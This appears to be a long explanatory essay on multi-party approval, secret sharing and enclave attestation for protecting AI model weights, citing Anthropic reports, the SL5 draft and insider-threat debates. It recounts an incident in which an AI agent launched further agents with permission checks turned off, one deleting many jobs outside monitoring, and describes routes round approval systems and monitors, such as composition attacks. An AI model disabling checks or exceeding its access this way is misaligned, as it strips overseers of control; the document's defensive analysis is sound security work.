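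AI agents complicate approval because they choose their own actions while using access a person has given them. The rud.is summary describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the additional agents, so the company found out only because of the deletions. Anthropic said it had since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. Although no weights were stolen, the incident shows how one person's request can lead to many actions that no second person has considered.

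### Who can change the approval system

A maintainer who can add approvers to the approval system or switch it off can bypass it without anyone else's approval. Snowflake, a company that stores business data, warns in its guide *Multi-party Approval* that an attacker with one administrator's account could turn off multi-factor login or deactivate a customer's encryption keys. Snowflake therefore lets customers require a second administrator to approve such changes.

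Google offers a similar feature for its office software. In *Introducing more granular controls for multi-party approvals for sensitive admin actions* (2025), Google Workspace announced that administrators could choose which settings need a second person's approval. A company that uses such a feature should also require a second person to approve changes to the list of protected settings. Otherwise, one administrator could remove a setting from the list and then change it alone.

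Monzo designed its broker to resist the engineers who maintain it. An engineer might use temporary administrator rights to read the broker's secrets from the memory of the machine running it, so Monzo runs the broker in an enclave, a sealed virtual machine in Amazon's cloud whose memory even the account's administrators can't read. An engineer might also install a new version of the broker that sends them the secrets, so Amazon's key service decrypts the secrets only for an enclave that proves, through attestation, that it is running an approved version. To install a new version, two engineers must reproduce the same build and then use the approval system itself to install it.

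By December 2023 Monzo had run the system for more than a year and said that no engineer could gain privileged access to its infrastructure without another engineer's approval. The bank still has to trust Amazon, which provides the enclaves and signs the proof of what they are running. Another way to keep the secrets from any one maintainer is to split them among several holders.

### Backups, and computers that belong to someone else

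A backup of a checkpoint is a complete copy with its own permissions. If a storage administrator can restore it to another machine without asking anyone, they can bypass the approval rule on the original. A developer therefore has to treat restoring a backup as access to the weights and require a second person to approve it.

The ten security controls in Anthropic's February 2026 report don't mention backups specifically. One of them stops anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter, which should reduce the number of stray copies but doesn't determine who can read the copies inside. Copies could also come from discarded drives, and Anthropic's 2025 report mentions procedures for destroying storage media securely.

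Developers also keep weights on other companies' computers. An online post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that an AI company's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers. A provider's administrator with access to the underlying machines may never have to go through the developer's approval system. Anthropic's 2025 report says that outside partners must have equivalent controls, including code review by more than one person, protections against insiders and approval for access to model deployments. These controls require a second person, but the provider chooses and supervises that person.

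Moving to its own data centres would make Anthropic responsible for more of these controls. In October 2026, as it expanded its data centres, Anthropic added goals for physical security and the security of the underlying computing platform to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety plans (Anthropic, 2026).

### Emergency access

Approval systems sometimes fail, and a faulty update could lock out every engineer while customers wait. Barrett and colleagues recommend a mechanism that bypasses the authorization system completely, called "breakglass" after the fire alarm behind a pane of glass. Only the team responsible for keeping the service running should normally be able to use it. Google normally gives no special access to people on its internal network, but its emergency route for network access should work only from "panic rooms" with additional physical security. The company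 should monitor every use, and the teams that may need the mechanism should test it regularly.

With breakglass access, a second person reviews the emergency use only afterwards. A Google team might review the past week's uses at its regular meeting, where colleagues who know the work can notice someone repeatedly opening a resource they don't need. This may work well for preventing outages and catching patterns of abuse, but a review after the fact can't stop someone from copying the weights. Barrett and colleagues also warn that without a culture of careful auditing, reviewers can start approving uses without scrutiny and emergency access can become routine.

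Monzo still requires two people in most emergencies. During an incident, a pair of engineers can raise their privileges together, which is fast enough for routine use. A full bypass is needed only when the approval system has failed.

An engineer working alone to repair the approval system might alter it, even if the emergency procedure doesn't let her read the weights. Monzo's enclave offers some protection against this, because an engineer who restarts a modified version of the broker won't get its secrets. An AI developer could use the same design to let one person restore the approval service at night but not change its rules.

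### What Anthropic still had to finish

Anthropic's 2025 report also lists unfinished work, beginning with "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls." An exception might be an old tool that can't request approval, or a team with permission to work under different rules for a while. The company also planned to better track whether staff resolved exceptions on time, fix risks sooner after they appear, automate more safeguards, and consult outside experts more often. In the announcement published with the report, Anthropic said it was still improving its controls' coverage and its mitigations against more sophisticated insiders. Its standard leaves this group out of scope, and the group includes anyone who can request access to the weights.

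The report doesn't give the number of exceptions or identify the controls they affect. Both matter because an exception to a two-party rule may let one person get access alone. But a precise list would also help a thief find those exceptions. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic attached a note to its description of second-employee approval and redacted part of it for public safety. According to rud.is, the August report still listed two-party approval among its ten controls and had redacted caveats on six of them, without identifying which six. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the remaining gaps are minor or would let one engineer reach the weights.

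In its October 2026 roadmap, Anthropic aimed to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027, reasoning that security depends on its weakest link. The company also aims, by 1 January 2027, to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. If those records include every read of the weights, the company could compare them with its approvals and investigate any unapproved read.

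## Splitting keys and tying them to approved machines

Someone who can alter or bypass an approval system may be able to read the weights without anyone else's approval. A company can make this harder by encrypting the weights so that no employee can decrypt them alone. It can divide the decryption key among several people, or release the key only to machines that run approved software.

### A key that takes two people to rebuild

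Shamir (1979) opens *How to Share a Secret* with a textbook puzzle, which he solves with arithmetic instead of padlocks. Eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With padlocks, every group of five needs a lock that none of its members can open. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

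The simplest version relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point doesn't. Suppose the decryption key is the number 7, and a company wants any two of three employees, Ana, Ben and Chloe, to be able to recover it. The company picks a line that has the value 7 at x = 0 and a random slope, in this case 5:

$$f(x) = 7 + 5x \pmod{17}$$

"Modulo 17" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17, so the numbers return to 0 after 16, like hours on a clock. Each employee receives one point on the line, called a share. Ana gets (1, 12). Ben gets (2, 0), because 7 + 10 is 17, which leaves no remainder. Chloe gets (3, 5), because 7 + 15 is 22, which leaves 5.

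Ana and Ben can recover the key by working out the slope. Their values go from 12 to 0 in one step, a change of −12, so the slope is 5 modulo 17. Going back one step from Ana's point to x = 0 gives the key, 12 − 5 = 7. Ana and Chloe get the same key. Their values change by −7 over two steps, and −7 is 10 modulo 17, so the slope is half of 10, which is again 5.

On her own, Ana knows only that the key plus the slope equals 12 modulo 17. If the key were 0, the slope would be 12; if it were 1, the slope would be 11; if it were 16, the slope would be 13. Each of the 17 possible keys fits exactly one slope, and the company chose the slope at random, so her share contains no information about the key, and more computing power wouldn't help her find it.

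This depends on the modulus. In ordinary whole numbers, Ben's share would be 17, and he would know that 17 equals the key plus twice the slope. The key would then have to be odd, which rules out half the possibilities.

Real keys are far larger numbers, and larger quorums use curves instead of lines. For a k-of-n quorum, the company chooses a random polynomial of degree k − 1, which can be determined from any k points but no fewer. Each share is about as long as the secret, so a company would split the short key rather than the two-terabyte checkpoint.

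A 2-of-3 quorum also survives accidents. If Chloe loses her share and a thief copies Ben's, Ana and Ben can still recover the key and the thief can't. In its 2025 election, the International Association for Cryptologic Research split the decryption key among three trustees and required all three parts to count the votes, so that no two trustees could collude. Schneier reported in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that one trustee lost his part and the association had to void the election. According to Turner, a journalist at the news site DIGIT, it then adopted a 2-of-3 threshold. This tolerates one lost part but lets two trustees collude. An AI company faces the same choice, and losing access to its own model would be much more expensive than repeating an election.

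One person with enough shares can rebuild the key alone, because the arithmetic depends only on the number of shares and not on who holds them. Shamir used this deliberately to let a company president sign cheques alone, by giving the president three shares in a scheme that needed three. It can also happen by accident, for instance if Ana keeps a backup of Ben's share.

### Using a key without rebuilding it

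Shamir described a cheque-signing machine that reads three executives' cards, rebuilds the company's signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The machine holds no secrets between uses, so he saw no need to protect it against inspection. But it would still need protection against alteration, because an engineer who made it keep a copy of the key could then sign cheques without anyone's card. A split key for model weights has the same weakness if its holders combine their shares even once on a computer that one person controls.

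Threshold cryptography avoids this by never rebuilding the key. NIST (2025) defines a threshold scheme as one in which several parties jointly perform an operation, such as signing or decrypting, while the key is divided among them.

Ana and Ben's shares show how this is possible. Doubling Ana's share and subtracting Ben's gives 24, which is 7 modulo 17, the key. Suppose they need to multiply 4 by the key without revealing their shares. Ana multiplies 4 by her share and gets 48, or 14 modulo 17. Ben multiplies 4 by his and gets 0. A colleague doubles Ana's result and subtracts Ben's to get 28, which is 4 × 7, without anyone combining the shares. In this toy example, the colleague could divide by 4 to find the key. Real schemes use operations that are impractical to reverse, such as raising a number to a secret power under suitable modular arithmetic.

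NIST is still gathering reference material on these schemes. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) set out the terms for submissions in January, and NIST scheduled a third round of preview talks for September and October.

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores a key and uses it internally, so other computers can ask it to decrypt something but can't extract the key. Many modules can require a quorum, such as three of five administrators with smart cards, before they perform a sensitive operation. Unlike in a threshold scheme, the whole key exists in one place, and the device's software enforces the quorum. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) notes that key services in general let someone decrypt the weights without knowing the key, as long as the service's policy permits it.

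Both methods protect the key better than they protect the weights. Companies commonly encrypt a large file with a data key, then encrypt the data key with a master key. The holders or the module use the master key to unlock the data key, which goes to the machine that will read the weights. An engineer who controls that machine can copy the data key or the decrypted weights, no matter how many people helped unlock them. The holders may also have been misled about what they were approving, as signers of cryptocurrency transfers have been.

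### Keys that only approved machines receive

A company can close this gap by releasing the data key only to an enclave like the one that protects Monzo's broker. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the checkpoint stays encrypted in ordinary storage. When an enclave starts, the hardware computes a measurement, a hash of the software loaded in the enclave. The enclave generates a new public and private key pair, and the hardware then signs a document that contains the measurement and the public key.

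A key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved software. If both checks pass, the service encrypts the data key with the enclave's public key and sends it back. Only the enclave has the private key, so an engineer who intercepts the message can't read it. The enclave recovers the data key and decrypts the weights in its protected memory.

Staff can therefore operate a model without holding readable weights. In Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, only a small program called the loader handles the decrypted weights, which it sends to the AI chips. Most of the server's software runs outside the protected area, where engineers can change it often without reaching the weights. The chips run only programs that several engineers have reviewed and the company's build service has signed. Anthropic presented this as early research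 and said it was too soon to predict what designs would result.

Under such a system, our engineer could restart servers, send prompts and even take the encrypted checkpoint home. The theft would still matter, because she could keep the file until someone stole the key or broke the encryption. No one would have to give approval each time the model loaded, since the key service would run the same check automatically.

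The paper's design covers only inference (running a finished model), not training, fine-tuning or research into a model's internal workings. Ordinary training produces checkpoints that are readable until someone encrypts them. An engineer investigating a faulty checkpoint works at this stage, so the company still needs an approval workflow for it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying the readable copies after encryption or training the model inside a protected environment from the start. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the whole field, still listed confidential computing, the general name for these methods, among the measures to implement.

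### The Weight Custody Manifest

Some customers want to run a developer's model on their own servers, where the developer can't supervise the staff. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this situation. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, described it as a developer preview with a specification, a software kit and a public test suite.

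The manifest identifies a set of weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence required to unlock them. The developer and the custodian, who runs the key-release service, both sign the manifest. When a server requests the key, the service sends a random challenge that the server must include in its signed evidence, which stops anyone from reusing old evidence. The server must also renew its permission at set intervals. If it doesn't, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key.

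Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, tried the public example in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The service released the key to software with the approved measurement and refused it to a modified version, because its measurement wasn't on the approved list.

That example tests the rule's logic but can't show that any hardware enforces it. It runs in one Python process, with synthetic hardware evidence and a placeholder key, and loads no weights. All 91 test cases passed, but they use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. The example also creates both the developer's and the custodian's signatures, so two valid signatures don't prove that two people agreed.

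OPAQUE says it separately ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. That is better evidence, though it comes from the company that designed the standard. Pogorelec noted that even on real hardware, a valid signature doesn't rule out that an attacker has extracted the signing key from the chip. Such an attacker could forge evidence that a machine was running approved software.

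Approved software may also be unsafe. Siddique wrote that if an approved application has a function for exporting weights, attestation does not remove that function. Someone has to find the function before adding the application's measurement to the manifest.

### What current AI chips leave exposed

Protected environments began in ordinary processors, and chipmakers have since extended them to GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system with an Intel processor and NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the server's operating system never has. The hardware also encrypts data travelling between the processor and the GPUs, and between GPUs. The GPUs release their session keys only after evidence from both the processor and the GPUs has been checked.

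*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the SL5 task force, still found gaps in the protection of Blackwell GPUs. These GPUs rely on the processor's protected environment to isolate their memory and verify code, so they can't independently keep out an attacker who breaks into that environment. The draft calls for AI chips that can themselves block the rest of the server, even when an administrator has full control of it.

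Commercial chipmakers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise their chips will withstand. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that current NVIDIA GPUs control which software may read the weights in their memory but don't encrypt that memory. The GPU reads the weights every time it processes data, and encrypting them there would slow it too much. A technician with the skill and equipment to read the memory directly could therefore bypass the software controls. Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection wherever the weights are unencrypted, perhaps including circuits that erase the weights when someone interferes. Until chips have this protection, a company has to rely on locked rooms and a second person watching the technician.

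A third gap is the composition attack, in which someone combines permitted operations to extract data that none of them would reveal alone. For example, a model routinely multiplies a table of weights by a list of input numbers. If the list is all zeros except for a single 1, the result is one column of the table. Someone who can repeat this for every column and send out the results with another permitted operation can copy the table using only approved code.

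The draft suggests two defences. The chip could accept operations only in an approved sequence, as a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does. Alternatively, developers could fuse many small operations into larger ones and verify that these can't leak weights, alone or together. The draft leaves open whether either approach is practical for training and for research into models, where engineers often need new operations.

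Gaps in the hardware take years to fix, because chipmakers have to develop security features and include them before they finalise a design for manufacture. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but it doesn't assume in its draft that suitable chips will be available in time.

### Who controls the policy, the software and the shares

An engineer who can't read the weights may still be able to change the rules for releasing the key. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an attacker takes over one administrator's account on Amazon's cloud. The attacker finds the encrypted weights and the key that protects them, edits the key's policy to grant themselves access, and decrypts the weights without going through an enclave. If one employee can make that edit alone, the company's specialised hardware doesn't enforce a two-person rule.

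Even if a company requires two people to approve every policy change, its cloud provider's staff may be able to override the policy. The company could instead run the key service on its own machine, which it would then have to secure, or inside an enclave that generates the key and never releases it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that RAND in effect requires the enclave for SL4 and SL5. They also suggest keeping the key service for especially risky models offline until someone needs to load the weights. If connecting it takes two people, an engineer can't bring it online alone to request the key.

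Whoever approves the enclave's software has similar power. An ordinary access approval may last an hour, whereas an approved program can obtain the key on any suitable machine until someone removes the program from the list. If a reviewer misses one harmful line of code, the hardware will protect a program that leaks the weights. Reproducing the build, as Monzo's engineers do, catches only code inserted after the review.

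If the company finds a flaw in an enclave program and replaces it but leaves the old version on the approved list, our engineer could start the old version, exploit the flaw and obtain the weights without anyone's approval. A company could let one person remove a version but require two to add one, since a wrongful removal interrupts the service but doesn't expose the weights.

Some of the people who can undo these protections work for the chip manufacturer. The SL5 draft would have AI chips accept only firmware (the chip's built-in software) signed by the manufacturer. That stops an AI company's administrators from installing their own version, but someone who can misuse the manufacturer's signing key could turn off memory isolation and attestation. The AI company has to trust the manufacturer to apply its own two-person rule.

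Companies also have to replace key holders who leave. With Shamir's scheme, making a matching share for Chloe's successor takes two existing shares unless someone has kept a copy of the key or the original line, so Ana normally can't make one alone. But in a hardware security module, the list of holders is a setting. If Ana has one card and can register another in an invented colleague's name, she can meet a quorum of two by herself.

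Old shares still work together after the company issues new ones. The company could draw a new line, 7 + 3x, which gives Ana 10, Ben 13 and Chloe's successor 16, all modulo 17. Ana's old share of 12 combined with Ben's new share of 13 gives 11, which is the wrong key. But if Ana and Chloe both kept their old shares, they can still recover the key, 7. To stop them, the company has to encrypt the checkpoint with a new key and destroy every copy encrypted with the old one, including any that Chloe might have taken with her.

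Anthropic has considered letting other organisations check the approved software and run independent key servers. If the enclave needed one key share from Anthropic's server and another from an outside organisation's, changing the policy on one server wouldn't be enough to release the key. The outside organisation would have to examine each new version of the software itself, because approving whatever Anthropic sent would leave the decision with Anthropic's reviewers.

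## What developers, standards and governments require

AI companies mostly decide for themselves when an employee needs a colleague's approval to access model weights. Standards bodies and governments have published rules and advice on securing weights, but most of these documents let the company choose which actions need two people, who may approve them, which attackers the two-person rule should stop and who checks that it works.

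### Which acts need two people

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes a dual authorization control, AC-3(2), which Thiergart and colleagues reprint in their SL5 draft. It requires two authorised people to approve certain privileged commands or other actions before the system carries them out, but each organisation chooses which actions to list. A company could list only the deletion of backups and still let one engineer export a checkpoint. It could also skip the control, because NIST leaves it out of its standard sets for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems.

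On RAND's scale, multi-party approval starts at SL3. The scale isn't binding, but some developers refer to it. Google DeepMind's first safety framework, published in May 2024, described a security level at which nobody outside the core research team could access raw weights unilaterally. The February 2025 version used RAND's scale instead, and recommended about SL2 for models that could help someone build a biological weapon and SL3 or higher for models that could greatly speed up AI research. Under those recommendations, a developer would need multi-party approval only for the models that could speed up AI research.

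Like NIST, the SL5 task force lets companies choose which actions need two-person approval, but its draft tells them to concentrate on operations involving the protected models or the keys that encrypt them. The draft also prohibits some actions that would otherwise need approval. Engineers may not use interactive coding environments inside the enclaves that hold the weights, even with a colleague's consent, and all code must pass testing and be signed before it runs there.

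Anthropic has planned to use multi-party authorization, but its policy doesn't require it. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework that ties stronger safeguards to more capable models, and since May 2025 Anthropic has applied safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) to its best models. In a non-binding plan from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its page of policy updates, the company said it would use multi-party authorization and mandatory code review to remove persistent, high-privilege access to weights. The ASL-3 Security Standard in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) includes "weight access minimization and monitoring" but doesn't mention a second person. It leaves the method open because Anthropic decided in 2024 to specify outcomes instead of particular controls. The company could therefore replace two-party approval with something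 it considered equally good without changing the standard.

OpenAI said in June 2024 that it required more than one person to approve access to the storage that holds its sensitive research weights. Under their 2025 frameworks, Meta would restrict a model that it rated a critical risk to a small number of experts, and Microsoft would restrict the weights of its most capable models mainly to research, safety and security teams. xAI's 2025 framework sets the goal of stopping a motivated thief without state backing. None of these three commitments is a two-person rule, so anyone with access could still act alone unless the company also requires approval.

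The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must state which attackers, including insiders, their security is meant to withstand. For unreleased weights, they authorise each person who needs access, require multi-factor login, and audit the permissions at least every six months. They also run background checks on people who could get access. None of these measures requires a second person to agree; multi-factor login only makes one person prove their identity in two ways. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders, but it too lets them choose the method.

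### Who may approve

Under AC-3(2), NIST requires only that both people be authorised. In its notes, it suggests that organisations consider rotating dual-authorization duties to make collusion harder, much as Clark and Wilson suggested choosing people at random. Anthropic publicly describes the approver as a second employee but doesn't explain who qualifies.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues sorts every job into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access (SenL-1) to custody of the weights (SenL-5). Everyone would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. At the top two levels, the company would also interview employees and their references. Custodians would accept restrictions on what they do after they leave, and the company would screen them again every 13 months, compared with every 18 months at the lowest level.

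The draft requires at least one custodian to take part in any dual authorization for an operation on the weights. It doesn't require the other person to be a custodian, or say whether the custodian should request or approve the operation. A company could therefore let a custodian make the request and a less thoroughly vetted colleague approve it. That would offer little protection if the colleague knew less about the weights or didn't feel able to refuse someone more senior.

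The draft's physical rule is stricter. Two authorised people must be present at all times in a Red Zone, a shielded area where a company stores or processes its protected models. Custodians may enter unescorted, but one must stay with anyone else who enters, including a vendor's technician or an employee one level down, and the company logs what that person does. Interlocking doors stop anyone from slipping in behind an authorised person. The rule resembles the Air Force's no-lone zone, but the Red Zone guidance doesn't include the Department of Energy's condition that each person know enough to recognise a wrong act, so two custodians could comply even if one didn't understand the other's work on a server.

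The task force values a second person partly because it doubts that companies can vet employees well enough on their own. Private employers can use only the sources the law allows. The draft leaves open whether they will need government help, perhaps through classified contracts or new legislation, to keep out people working for the most capable states. A second approver only partly makes up for weak vetting, since a state that can get one agent past it may be able to get two.

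### The employees Anthropic's standard leaves out

On 14 May 2025, eight days before announcing ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed a footnote about which attackers its security standard covers. The standard is meant to protect weights against hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and state programmes that don't single out Anthropic. It also covers attacks by the company's own employees, but the new footnote excluded "sophisticated" insiders and any insider working for a state. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

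Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them, regardless of skill. An accountant who can't request access is a "basic" insider, even if they are good at hacking. Anthropic's two-party control rule governs people who can request access, so it applies to employees whom Anthropic doesn't promise to stop under its standard.

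The rule can still serve the standard's purpose because it also hinders outsiders. Anthropic says in its February 2026 Risk Report that second-employee approval makes it harder for "single points of compromise" to lead to unauthorised access. A criminal who takes over an engineer's account, which is a threat within the standard's scope, still needs a colleague of the engineer to approve the request.

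Anthropic justified the change by considering the two dangers that trigger ASL-3. The first is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic argued that this danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they would more likely get one through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights. The second danger is a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Here the company worried mainly that the model itself might sabotage its work, which could happen without theft.

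Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected publicly the day after the ASL-3 announcement. He pointed out that Anthropic hadn't explained what counts as a system that processes weights. He thought the exclusion might apply to a large share of the technical staff if the phrase covers everyone who works with weights other than through a tightly restricted interface. He also doubted that a company could be highly protected against organised criminals without being protected against those employees, since criminals often hack an employee and use their access.

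Greenblatt's argument about criminals is persuasive but not conclusive, because an employee has advantages that a hacker using her account may lack. She knows which reasons her colleagues accept and can answer follow-up questions in person. An approver who phones her to check a request could stop the hacker, but she could still fool the approver if the request were her own. Anthropic hasn't published how much of its security depends on employees being honest.

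On weapons, Greenblatt replied that someone might steal a model for its commercial value and then let it spread, which could give many people an unguarded copy. On AI research, he noted that ASL-3 has to be enough until a model reaches the next threshold. The 2025 policy set that threshold at a model that could fit about two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to early 2024, into one year. A model just short of the threshold would be far more useful than an entry-level researcher, and a rival developer or a state would have good reason to steal it.

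Greenblatt also worried that if Anthropic's protections met the new standard but not the old one, the company might have been breaking its own policy when it decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. He acknowledged innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep, and said that other companies' security commitments were worse. He added that employees often judge their company's security by how easily they could steal the weights. Once the standard excludes those employees as a threat, one who finds an easy way to steal the weights can't cite it as a breach.

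### Whether a cloud provider's staff are insiders

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run Claude in their data centres, and Anthropic's security standard requires protection against corporate espionage teams. One writer argued in an online post that these facts put Anthropic in breach of its policy. He wrote that an executive at one of the providers could give a team physical access to a machine running Claude, and that a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty. He thought this unlikely to happen soon, but the standard makes no exception for attackers who are unlikely to try.

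Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections applied without exception wherever the company deployed its models, including the cloud. Another Anthropic employee said that the scenario was outside the policy's scope because of the May 2025 change. On this reading, people with authorised access at cloud providers also count as insiders. The employee also doubted that executives at these companies would approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable.

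The post's author replied that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. He and others had expected the exclusion to cover perhaps 50 to 100 people, but he estimated that the broader reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000. The Anthropic employee didn't think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access. The employee had understood a sophisticated insider to be someone authorised to access the weights themselves and, even after asking around, wasn't sure why the footnote instead referred to access to "systems that process" them.

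A data-centre technician may be able to open a server without having permission to read anything on it. If access to the machine is enough to make the technician a sophisticated insider, Anthropic doesn't promise to stop them, even though they may never go through its approval system. If only permission to read the weights counts, the standard still requires protection against the technician, and Anthropic has to show that its protections would work against someone with physical access to the hardware.

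A commenter defended the providers by describing Amazon's Nitro servers, which are designed so that no Amazon employee, even one with the highest privileges, can read a customer's data. NCC Group, a security firm, had examined the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The post's author replied that people with unlimited physical access have often defeated such protections. He has a point about the hardware, since current NVIDIA GPUs don't encrypt the memory that holds the weights. But a technician would still need the skill and equipment to read that memory, and would have to avoid being caught.

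In April 2026, contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to several Claude models, including an unreleased one. They could use that model for about two weeks, according to rud.is. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out. The contractors could only send prompts to the models and never reached any weights, but the case shows that suppliers' workers can pose an insider threat.

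The Anthropic employee promised to push for clearer or revised wording in the next version of the policy. The February 2026 Risk Report kept the disputed phrase and still listed corporate espionage among the threats the company's security covers.

### What Anthropic promises now

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to separate what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argued that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. The policy still includes a promise to maintain or improve Anthropic's ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's summaries of the three later revisions, up to version 3.3 in May, don't mention any change to weight security.

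The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding about insiders. They apply once AI can greatly accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic says a developer should then make a strong argument that even malicious employees with the highest level of access couldn't use its models to help cause a catastrophe. The controls should bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic also recommends security against theft roughly equivalent to RAND's SL4, which would include multi-party approval. But it says it can't commit to following these recommendations unless other developers do too.

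These recommendations may soon apply. Anthropic wrote in its October 2026 roadmap that AI could plausibly reach this point as early as the start of 2027. The company expects to finish most of its current security projects by then, including AI monitoring of its staff's development work. It also plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, though in May it doubted that fully isolated networks were feasible within a year or two.

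Anthropic has also changed its explanation for leaving out sophisticated insiders. In May 2025 it said that its models' abilities didn't warrant protection against such insiders. In the February 2026 Risk Report, it said instead that stopping them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The August report repeated the exclusion and added that no leading AI developer could stop sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers, according to rud.is. Both explanations could be true. If protection isn't needed, the company can wait for more dangerous models before adding it, but if protection is needed and out of reach, every more capable model increases the risk from the people who can already request access.

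According to the same summary, Anthropic expects the task to get harder. The company is adding computers from providers whose security varies, and its models are improving faster than its defences. Thieves also have more reason to steal the weights as Anthropic closes other ways to copy a model's abilities, such as training a rival model on the original model's answers.

Anthropic withholds parts of its roadmap from the public, partly to avoid revealing its current protections to attackers, but it gives the full version to all full-time employees. Staff can then notice when the company falls behind, but an insider may also learn which protections are unfinished. The Department of Defense, by contrast, bars people who have studied how to bypass a weapon's controls from the teams that handle that weapon.

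### Who checks

The company applying the rule usually decides whether it works. Secure government facilities in the United States need accreditation from a government official, but under the SL5 draft, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager would accredit its facilities. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company had met the ASL-3 standard. Even if both are conscientious, they may have reasons to want a model released on time.

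Anthropic planned for outsiders to test its security. Independent experts would validate its assessment of the risks, a sample-based audit would check whether its controls worked in practice, and skilled testers would regularly try to break in. The audit could show, for instance, whether everyone who had recently read a checkpoint had a second person's approval. The company promised to share the findings with its management, so the public may never see them. It also planned an annual review by an outside organisation, but only of whether it had followed the policy's procedures. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults about the policy, has been able to request external reviews of the company's Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

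METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developers' safety claims, reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's February report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work (METR, 2026). One of its staff then spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. rud.is reports that Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

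In its August Risk Report, Anthropic admitted other gaps. Its monitoring doesn't cover all use of AI agents inside the company, and there are simple ways to turn it off, according to rud.is. Only the unredacted version describes those weaknesses in detail.

METR's work concerned what Anthropic's models might do, not whether an employee could get the weights without a second person's approval. Still, one tester found new vulnerabilities in the monitoring in only three weeks, which is a reason for caution about the approval system. Anthropic has also partly redacted its description of that system. The approval system might be more secure than the monitoring, but outsiders have no published test by which to judge it.

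In its October 2026 roadmap, Anthropic said it had recently committed to embedding independent evaluators and giving them deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. If their work extended to weight security, they could compare a sample of approvals with the logs of who read the weights, or watch testers try to obtain a checkpoint without a second person's approval.

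The EU's AI Office can also demand documents from developers and evaluate their models under the AI Act. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support deeper access for independent evaluators, including who would fund them, what they would need to see and how to protect their independence. Unless evaluators can see the records of who approved access to model weights, they could study a company's models closely without learning whether one employee acting alone can copy the weights of its best models.

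## How often the second person catches a bad request

No AI developer appears to have published how often its approvers turn down requests for model weights, or how many bad requests they let through. An approver can catch a bad request only if they have time to examine it, know enough to recognize the problem, can see what the system will actually do, and can judge the request without depending on the requester. The nearest measurements come from code review, where researchers can plant a flaw in a program and count the reviewers who notice it. Code review also protects weights directly, because an engineer who gets a harmful change past a reviewer may never need to request access.

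### What reviewers notice

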